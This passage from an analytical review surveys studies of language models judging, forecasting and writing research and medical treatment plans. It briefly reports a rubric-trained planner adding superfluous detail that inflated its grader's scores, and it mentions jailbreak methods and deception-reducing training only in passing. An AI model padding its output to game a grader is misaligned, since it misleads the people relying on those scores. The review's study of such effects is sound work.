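share right in exactly one order = 2 × (single-presentation accuracy − both-orders accuracy) = 2 × (66% − 43%) = 46%.

In the remaining 11% or so of pairs, Opus 4.6 preferred the flawed design both times. When its two answers agreed, it was right about 80% of the time. So a scientist choosing between two designs should ask the model twice, swapping the order, and treat the result as inconclusive if its preference changes.

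When models were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. To check whether these successes were lucky, they had another model compare the reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of such cases, Opus 4.6 had named the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered, so it could evidently understand a flaw and still prefer the flawed design when the order changed.

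### What models mistake for rigour

The models made several recurring mistakes in their written reasoning. One noticed that the captions in a flawed design leaked information, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak, while the original design left its procedure unspecified. Another treated agreement with common practice in the field as evidence that a design was sound. Some repeated the flawed design's justification as if it were an independent argument, and one claimed to remember the original paper but misquoted it.

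Models can make the same mistakes when judging real plans, because scientists explain and defend their choices in them. A model may rate a plan that describes a bad procedure in detail above one that describes a good procedure vaguely.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Giving the models separate reviews of the two designs also helped, even though this didn't reveal that anyone had tampered with either. A scientist could therefore ask about confounded comparisons, leaked data and unfair baselines one at a time. But every pair in this test contained a flaw, so the results don't show how many false alarms such questions would raise about a sound plan.

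More reasoning also improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but it didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning effort was as accurate as most other models at their highest.

### Judging one plan at a time

Most people who ask a model about a plan have only one. When models scored the soundness of each proposal alone, from 0 to 100, every model did worse than it had with pairs, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was again the best, giving the sound version the higher average score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

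Even that figure overstates how useful the model is as a reviewer. The scoring guide described anything from 70 to 89 as basically sound, so a model that gave the original 78 and the flawed copy 76 would count as correct even though it had approved both and given the scientist no reason to change her plan.

Pairs are easier because the two texts are almost identical, so the altered passage stands out and the model only has to decide which version is better. A missing control would also stand out, because the other version would include it. With a single plan, the model has to find the weak point without a second version for comparison. A model's success on a pair in one format was only weakly related to its success on the same pair in the other.

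The benchmark's scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will catch a flaw in a real draft. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved, which makes the test harder in some ways than ordinary reviewing. But real plans can also have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare them with, difficulties that the benchmark leaves out.

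Some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid benchmark items. Reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 items, one reviewer per item, and decided whether the flaw was real and serious enough to make the design worse. Ebadian and colleagues had deliberately oversampled difficult items, and after adjusting for this they estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Among reviewed items that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had all failed, only 66% were valid. Reviewers often regarded the altered method as a legitimate alternative.

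A perfect judge with an arbitrary but consistent preference on the other 14% would score about 93%, so the best models fall roughly 15 points short of what is achievable, though they are 22 points below 100%. How far human researchers would fall short is unclear. Before learning which version contained the flaw, reviewers chose the original in 59% of cases, but this isn't a fair human baseline because they could answer "unclear" and the sample over-represented items that models had failed.

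The study doesn't test whether models avoid these flaws in their own plans. Its results weakly suggest that skill at generating plans can differ from skill at evaluating them, because Opus 4.6 planned and inserted flaws that it then often failed to count against the flawed design. Removing easy pairs may have exaggerated that failure.

### Will it work?

Testing a research idea can take a long time. In one earlier project, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict the result beforehand. Each of their 1,585 test items describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The model predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them.

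Each model compared the two options in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did about as well or only slightly better, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers.

Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but the score for guessing depends on how a model guesses. A model that flips a coin for every answer gets both orders right only 25% of the time, while one that always prefers the longer description is consistent and gets about 50%. GPT-4.1 may have answered consistently but no more accurately than chance, or it may have judged better than chance but lost credit when its answers changed with the order. If it was consistent on 80% of the pairs, for example, then 65% of its consistent answers were right.

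Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 pairs with known winners. With the search tool, the fine-tuned model was right 77% of the time. Adding the model's own written reasoning to the training data brought no improvement, probably because a model that predicts poorly produces little good reasoning to learn from.

Human experts found the task difficult too. Twenty-five researchers in language processing predicted the results of 45 pairs in their own areas. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human total to just 27. The seven-pair difference between the majority vote and the system could partly be luck, but the experts were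 clearly not much better at forecasting than the system.

### Could the models already know the answers?

A model trained on a paper may have memorized which method won. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to earlier papers.

Scientists usually publish new methods that beat old ones, so a system could do well by backing whichever idea looks newer. The researchers found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas didn't mislead it much. They then had a model propose other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't, so the system was somewhat sensitive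 to such features.

The test least open to leakage used unpublished ideas, but its result is also the weakest statistically. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a benchmark, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B. They also tested the model on Wen and colleagues' test set and on newer leaderboards in areas outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. In all the figures below, an answer counts as correct only if the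 model gets the pair right in both orders.

| System | Specially trained to forecast? | Wen and colleagues' test | Mule and colleagues' main test | Newer leaderboards in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with paper search | No | 51–52% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 with paper search | Yes | 77.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | No | – | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | No | 20.1% | 25.3% | 12.6% |
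| Qwen3-8B, naming only the winner | Yes | 63.4% | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | Yes | 67.5% | 71.4% | 49.1% |

On the main test, the small trained model easily beat GPT-5, which had no special training. Outside language processing, that advantage nearly disappeared. The model seems to have learned much more about which methods win in one field than about what makes a method work in general.

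Leakage is also harder to exclude here. Mule and colleagues kept the ideas in the training and test sets separate, but both sets cover the same years, and Qwen3's original training data may have covered the test ideas. Without fine-tuning, the model did no better than chance, which suggests it wasn't just repeating memorized results, although fine-tuning can teach a model to use information from its original training. The newer leaderboards are a stricter check, and scores on them were far lower.

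The version of Qwen3-8B in the last row made good forecasts but often gave superficial reasons for them, such as choosing an idea for being more recent when neither description included a date. A scientist might use its forecast to decide which of two experiments to run first, but its explanation wouldn't help her improve either one.

Forecasting matters less when experiments are quick and cheap. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed an experiment, saw its results and designed the next, while a separate model did the coding. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, with an estimated advantage equivalent to getting the same result with 2.3 times less experimental computing (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). A model may therefore be good at experimenting but mediocre at forecasting, because it can drop a bad idea as soon as the results come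 in. Someone who wants a verdict on a plan for a two-year study needs a model that forecasts well.

### Is it worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. They compared models with researchers because no leaderboard can show whether a project is worth a year of someone's time.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question described defences that did well on benchmarks but failed against new attacks in practice, and asked what research would help. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

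At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 49% of all the revised judgements, but on 68% of those in which they reported strong confidence. The improvement therefore came from combining discussion with a filter for confidence.

To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

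Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, this doesn't necessarily mean that the model was worse than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI evidently hasn't automatically improved scores on this test.

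Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, though they were instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

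Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants. A scientist who has settled on a question may want the plan that answers it best, but a model that takes the question for granted would not help much if the scientist wants to know whether it is worth asking.

### How much the worth test can show

*TASTE* is too small to rank models that score 50% and 55%, because its margin of error is about ten percentage points for each model. The pairs also overlap, because one proposal can appear in up to ten of them. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this, and that ten researchers from two organisations may not represent their field.

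Another problem is that Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and also acted as a judge in choosing which drafts to keep. This may have removed the differences that models detect most easily, leaving only proposals that a model would rate as good. Models could perform quite differently on proposals written by people, including bad ones.

The test also doesn't show which projects turned out to be valuable. Baig and colleagues reply that much safety research concerns future systems, so there may be no result to check against. They add that a model that predicts experts' preferences could replace some of their feedback. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of agreement with experts, but if the experts share a blind spot, a model without it will score lower.

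In their recorded discussions, the researchers often disagreed about a proposal's worth because they differed in what they expected, understood or knew. In 23% of cases they expected different outcomes, such as how widely a technique would work. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A model that forecast results better might therefore also judge worth better, but better forecasts would not resolve disagreements about how to weigh these criteria.

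Critics of the study also argued that neither the researchers nor the models had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time to discuss their scores. The models wrote relatively little reasoning and couldn't search the web or discuss their scores. The team replied that giving a model more time to reason is a fairer test than giving it a discussion, since a capable model should use that time at least as well. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't consistently help the other models.

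The team accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. This matters because researchers who hadn't talked barely agreed with one another. The results don't show that a scientist would get better advice from one colleague's first impression than from Fable 5.

Another way to measure worth is to see which papers other scientists use. *TastyBench* (2025) had models compare summaries of papers and predict which would gain citations faster, and the models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods, which often give away results. The researchers treated that score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. They concluded that models don't have such taste, but declined to say that models are worse than people.

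That caution seems right, since they doubted citations as a measure. A paper can gain citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous. A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the post about the benchmark, asked whether human researchers would score well either, and suggested comparing models' proposals with methods that later worked. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since compared models' own proposals with later publications. They found that the proposals match the research community's broad directions much better than its concrete approaches.

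### Comparing the three judgements

Models are best at judging soundness. Fable 5 was tested on judging both soundness and worth, and in each test guessing would be right half the time on a single comparison. It chose the sounder design in roughly 87% of single presentations, but the proposal researchers preferred in only 60%. Disagreement among researchers explains part of the difference, but not most of it, since Fable 5 covered just 10 of the 27 points between guessing and the researchers' estimated 77%.

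It is less clear how well models can predict whether a plan will succeed. Systems trained specially for this task have matched the best scores for judging soundness under the same both-orders rule, but only on the kind of research they trained on. The general models in the forecasting studies were much weaker, though they date from 2025 or earlier, so today's may forecast better. For now, a scientist using an ordinary chatbot has the most reason to heed its criticism that a comparison is unfair, and little reason to drop a project because it rates the idea as dull.

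## Originating research plans, with and without a human's starting idea

The scientist could ask a model to write a plan instead of judging hers. How much the model has to contribute depends on what she gives it. She may have an idea, such as a new way of training language models, and need experiments to test it. She may have only a goal, such as models that make fewer coding errors. Or she may name a field and ask what to work on. Researchers have tested all three situations, again mostly with AI research.

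### From an idea to a plan

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, gave models the central ideas of 200 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and asked for research plans with sections on background, literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. They left out papers that were public before the models' training data ended, so that no model could recall the study. From each paper, a model wrote yes/no questions about what a good plan should contain. A plan's score is the share of questions answered "yes", averaged over the five sections.

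One of the papers measures how much accuracy a chatbot loses after a user tricks it into ignoring its safety rules. GPT-5's plan for this idea got a "yes" on one question because it defined a suitable measure of accuracy, and a "no" on another because it didn't examine whether the loss is larger for harder tasks. A sound study could leave that analysis out, so the score partly measures resemblance to one particular paper. The questions also mainly detect omissions, so a plan that covers everything on the list but makes an unfair comparison could still score well.

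With a one-line request, GPT-5 scored 62.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 34.9%. GPT-5 did best on methods (70.9%), less well on experiments (56.7%) and worst on literature (47.7%), the hardest section for nearly every other model too. Letting GPT-5 search for papers didn't raise its score. Models sometimes added irrelevant details from their searches to their plans. When the researchers instead supplied up to three carefully chosen papers, every model improved. A scientist who knows the two or three papers closest to her idea should probably include them in her request.

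*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplied even more, giving models the task, related work and method from each of 300 papers and asking only for the experiments. GPT-5.2 compared each design with the paper's own and gave up to 5 points for each of six parts. These were the main tests, the *ablations* (which remove one component of a method to see what it contributes), any further analyses, the choice of datasets, the choice of existing methods to compare against, and the choice of measures of success. A part that relied on an invented dataset or a clearly unsuitable measure got zero.

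Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 18.62 points out of 30, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 18.22. Claude averaged 4.62 points for its further analyses but only 2.01 for its datasets. No model averaged more than 3 points for datasets, comparison methods or measures. Web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models, and it lowered GPT-5.2's total to 16.77. GPT-5.2's total rose to 20.47 when it had to choose datasets and comparison methods in a separate stage before planning the experiments.

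In both studies, models seem better at identifying the kind of experiment a question needs than at identifying a field's particular papers and datasets. The scoring may exaggerate this difference. Almost any new machine-learning method needs an ablation, so a model can easily match the paper on that point, but several datasets may be equally suitable and the paper used only some of them. GPT-5.2 also graded its own plans, which may have raised its score.

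Newer models still fall short on a broader set of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute, which includes planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the institute's standard for employees. But the tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the averages are weak evidence about planning.

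### Training a planner with a hidden checklist

A model that gets only a goal has to find the approach as well. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to do this by rewarding plans that satisfied a checklist, or rubric, that the model never saw. The method has four steps:

1. One model reads a published paper and writes down the goal its researchers started from, along with a list of things that a good plan for that goal must include. Another model cuts the list to ten items.
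2. The planner, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
3. The grader, a copy of Qwen3-30B that stays the same throughout training, sees the goal, the plan and the checklist. It decides which items the plan satisfies, and rejects an item if the relevant part of the plan is vague, poorly justified or breaks another of seven general guidelines.
4. Training makes plans that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and plans that scored below it less likely.

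The grader's reward for each plan is

reward = (items satisfied / items on the checklist) − (1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format, otherwise 0).

One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Some items on its checklist repeat requirements from the goal, such as working without human help. Others cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising, which the planner has to think of but the grader only has to look for.

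A copy of the same model can be a useful grader when it is shown extra information. Goel and colleagues call this advantage a "generator-verifier gap", though it is not a measured difference in skill. The extra information matters. In experiments with a smaller planner, training with the checklist and the guidelines raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Training with the guidelines alone raised it only to 20.9%.

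Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared Qwen3-30B's plans from before and after training, to test whether people would also prefer the new plans. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, which took 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, though its average rating was only slightly higher (7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31). They also rated 84% of the checklist items as necessary for a good plan.

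The experts preferred the trained model's plans for soundness in 73% of comparisons and for meeting the goal's requirements in 77%. But they found its plans more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in 44%. The reward probably explains both results, because adding something that might be on the checklist can raise the score, while adding an unnecessary step rarely lowers it. As training continued, the grader's scores kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same plans as less and less efficient. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores, so the researchers used a version from earlier in training.

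Nobody carried out any of these plans. The researchers also trained versions of the model on goals from medical papers, but a panel of models, rather than experts, judged the resulting plans. A similar panel agreed only weakly with the experts on the machine-learning plans (a kappa of 0.30, where chance is 0), so the reported improvement in medicine is less certain.

### When the model also chooses the problem

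A scientist who names only a field leaves the choice of problem to the model as well. *IdeaTaste* compared agents' proposals for new research with papers that people published in 2026. The agents could search a field's literature up to the end of 2025. One version of the task only described the field, while others assigned a topic, supplied a map of popular topics and methods, or let agents read earlier agents' proposals.

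By the study's measure, the 2026 papers matched only 11–14% of one another's ideas, because researchers rarely have the same idea. The agents matched the papers' ideas at 18% of that rate on average, or roughly 2%. Assigning a topic made the agents' proposals more varied but brought them little closer to what people did.

In one example, the problem was that some language models waste time moving parts of their network in and out of memory. The human researchers retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would favour those already loaded. One proposal, which was not obviously worse, left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need next.

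Matching human papers is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. These ratings come from a separate part of the study, in which 11 experienced reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100, with a separate column for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the highest-rated model overall.

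| | 2026 papers | All model proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The proposals were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lower on this than those that matched one (46.6 compared with 54.2), which suggests that most of the unusual ones were not good ideas that people had overlooked.

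The comparison disadvantages the models, though. The papers describe completed projects, and people tend to publish projects that succeed, whereas nobody had filtered the proposals. Reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated (and wrongly suspected 39% of the papers), so any prejudice against AI could have lowered the proposals' scores. The models were also mostly small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores come from only about 16 proposals, but they show that even a cheap model can write plans that reviewers consider as sound as published work.

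### Plans that somebody carried out

Reviewers can be wrong about which plans will work, so carrying the plans out is a better test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran this test on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

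On each test, the score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a method raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.70 on one test, it has closed 25% of the gap to 1.0. If it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.52 on another, it has closed 4%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, here √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10. A method gets zero if it leaves one or more tests unimproved or clearly damages the model's general abilities.

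For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven.

This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because they could revise theirs after seeing the results and the researchers could not. That is a big advantage under this scoring, since one test can reduce a method's score to zero and only the agents could then repair it. Every human proposal scored zero on three of the seven behaviours. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal, so their first ideas were probably no better than the researchers'. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

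Their second experiment is the most direct test of what a supplied idea adds. They started each of 30 new runs from one human proposal. The agents had to implement the proposal first and then improve it, but could abandon it after a fair try. In another 30 runs, agents worked on the same behaviours without a human proposal. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human proposals didn't help either.

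All the agents began with a survey of published methods, so even the runs without a proposal used human ideas. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether human ideas are worthless to these agents. Agents also tended to converge on whatever method dominated the literature. When they worked on the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods were variants of one published approach. An agent that starts from a researcher's idea may therefore end up with a similar method to one that doesn't. A bad starting point also wasted only half an hour. A good first idea should be worth much more when each attempt takes a year, as it can in medicine.

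The agents also had a score to aim for that people had designed. So did the agents in an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In that project, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week, and a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

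Agents do much worse when they have to match a new invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test covers only one invention, which is demanding to match because the researchers picked it after it had succeeded.

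Fable 5 looked far stronger in a contest run by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the best human method needed 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between them. But none of the 153 runs by 18 models produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Agents seem good at combining and tuning known methods when they can measure progress quickly, and much worse at inventing new ones.

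Language models also have trouble when the question doesn't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and had each paper's original authors grade the result. In both cases the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, but the design is unusually fair because the graders know the problem well and the model can't have read the answer.

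It can also be hard to tell who had the idea. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it followed up several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified.

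### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than a whole plan. Anthropic tested how well models make these smaller decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. Models saw the session up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the suggested one was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

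Comparing a model with a researcher at moments when the researcher went wrong favours the model. Suppose the two are equally good, and each picks a good step 80% of the time, independently of the other. The judge prefers a good step to a bad one and otherwise flips a coin. When the researcher chose badly, the model picks a good step 80% of the time and wins. It also wins half of the remaining cases, for a total of 90%. When the researcher chose well, the model ties 80% of the time and loses the rest, so it wins 40% after the coin flips.

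Anthropic also ran the second kind of comparison, on 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of them. The two results can't be averaged because nobody knows how common each kind of moment is. Falling short of 90% and 40% also doesn't show that the models are worse than the researchers. Difficult moments are probably difficult for both, so assuming independence overestimates how often the model should win.

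Hindsight adds another bias, because the judge knows where the researcher's step led but has to guess where the model's would have led. This helps the model when the researcher's step led nowhere and hurts it when the step worked. Anthropic says the detours don't allow a like-for-like comparison between people and models, and uses them mainly to compare models with one another. For that purpose, the rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence of progress, because every model faced the same moments.

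### Comparing writing with judging

Claude Fable 5 succeeded on a test of judging research, where it picked the sounder of two experiment designs, but failed on a test of originating research, where it had to match a newly invented training method. These results can't be compared directly. In the first test, every pair of designs contains a flaw, and the score expected from guessing is known. The second test lacks both features and also requires days of programming and experiments, so a model with an excellent plan could still fail.

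*Idea2Plan* comes closer to a direct comparison, because several models both wrote plans and graded a sample of 30 plans that people had also graded. The table shows how well each model wrote plans from the one-line request and how its grades compared with the human ones.

| Model | Score for its own plans | Share of its "yes" marks that were correct | Share of correct "yes" marks it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
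| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.7% | 77.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| o4-mini | 45.7% | 85.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.7% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 91.8% | 95.6% |

GPT-4.1's plans contained only about a third of what the questions required, though when it marked plans, it recognised 91% of the required items that were present. The best planner was also the best marker overall, but GPT-5 mini wrote the second-best plans and was the most lenient of the five markers. All five models, including o4-mini, which marked the plans in the main test, too often credited plans with items they lacked, so the planning scores are probably somewhat too high.

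However, the markers had a list of questions that the planners didn't see. A model has no such list when a scientist pastes in a draft. To compare judging and writing fairly, Huang and colleagues would have had to hide the questions from the markers too, and see which missing items they noticed.

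## Writing and checking treatment plans

A treatment plan has more standard parts than a research plan: a diagnosis, a drug and dose that suit the patient's other conditions and medicines, tests, and follow-up. Experts can therefore list what a good plan for a particular patient needs, but the list must allow for choices on which good doctors differ.

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), seven intensive-care pharmacists reviewed drug regimens written by 2023 models and decided which drugs they would stop. Across the regimens GPT-4 wrote for seven patients, the typical pharmacist would have stopped 19 drugs because there was a better choice, 7 because the patient didn't need them, and only 1 because it was an outright error. A grader who insisted on the best choice would therefore fail many plans that most doctors would find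 acceptable.

### How well models write plans

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that allows for several good answers. It uses 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. Eight models suggested good and bad responses to each question. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm), with 4 to 6 for actions that had no clear case for or against them. The physicians could also mark actions as interchangeable, so that a plan with one of two equivalent antibiotics isn't penalized for omitting the other.

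The researchers tested 20 general models and four medical tools that search the clinical literature before answering. Following a system's plan exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The medical tools did best. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system's plans reduced that risk by only about a third.

One case involved a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to the drug nivolumab but wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the next dose and refer her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to go ahead with the infusion, but more slowly and with drugs to dampen the reaction.

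That was an error of commission, but omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The scoring explains some of these omissions, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. Asking the general models to be complete improved their plans, so they were evidently able to produce more than they had first included.

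*IatroBench* (2026) also found higher average harm from omissions than from commissions in all six models tested, although one of the six, Claude Opus, was the grader. The doctor's pneumonia draft lacks advice on what to do if the patient gets worse. A model's plan may well omit the same advice, in which case comparing the two plans wouldn't reveal the omission.

In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used harder cases, asking eight models for second opinions on 190 published hospital cases, most of them unusual. Each model played up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then reviewed and revised a joint report. GPT-OSS-120B scored the reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers had tuned its instructions to bring its scores in line with six physicians' ratings of other cases.

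When the models had to fill in set headings, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.77 and Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest, averaged 2.20. Across all eight models, plans for tests and treatment averaged 2.74 with headings and 2.44 when the models wrote freely. Safety scores, which cover things such as contraindications, monitoring and when to seek urgent care, were slightly lower with headings, at 2.13 compared with 2.24 for free writing. Fewer than half of the reports got full marks for safety.

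The safety scores are also among the least trustworthy. On cases held out to check the judge, its safety scores differed from the physicians' by 1.07 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the management plan. Averaging over many cases reduces random errors, but not a consistent bias toward a certain kind of report. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also came second in its own ranking. And because journals published the cases between 2015 and 2023, the models' training data may have included the answers.

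Reviewing the joint report seems to have improved its factual accuracy more than its treatment plan. The final report scored much higher on factual accuracy than the lead specialist's reasoning did (2.39 against 1.74), but only slightly higher on management (2.74 against 2.71).

Metzger, Hossain and colleagues set a much easier task in *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI* (2026). In June 2025 they asked twelve tools to write a treatment plan for a 50-year-old man newly diagnosed with stage 2 hypertension. Six reviewers, a mix of medical students and faculty, rated the plans without knowing which tool had written them. They scored each plan from 1 to 3 on following the guideline, detail and reliability, so totals could run from 3 to 9. Perplexity got 8.17, OpenEvidence 7.92 and Dyna AI 3.75.

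ChatGPT followed the guideline most closely but totalled only 6.42. It lost points on reliability, which the reviewers scored by whether a plan cited sources and told the user to see a professional. Without that score, ChatGPT and OpenEvidence tie at 5.25 out of 6. The reviewers agreed only moderately, and each tool answered once. The request also mentioned no allergy, kidney problem or other medicine, so it tested recall of a guideline much more than the ability to adapt one to a patient.

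Older models sometimes wrote dangerous plans. In the intensive-care study, pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's regimens and 57% of their reviews of Claude 2's. One regimen included 250 millilitres of a concentrated salt solution that doctors usually give 30 millilitres at a time. The pharmacists disagreed even about which regimens were life-threatening. The eight such reports about GPT-4 concerned three patients, so on average fewer than three of the seven pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation for each of those patients.

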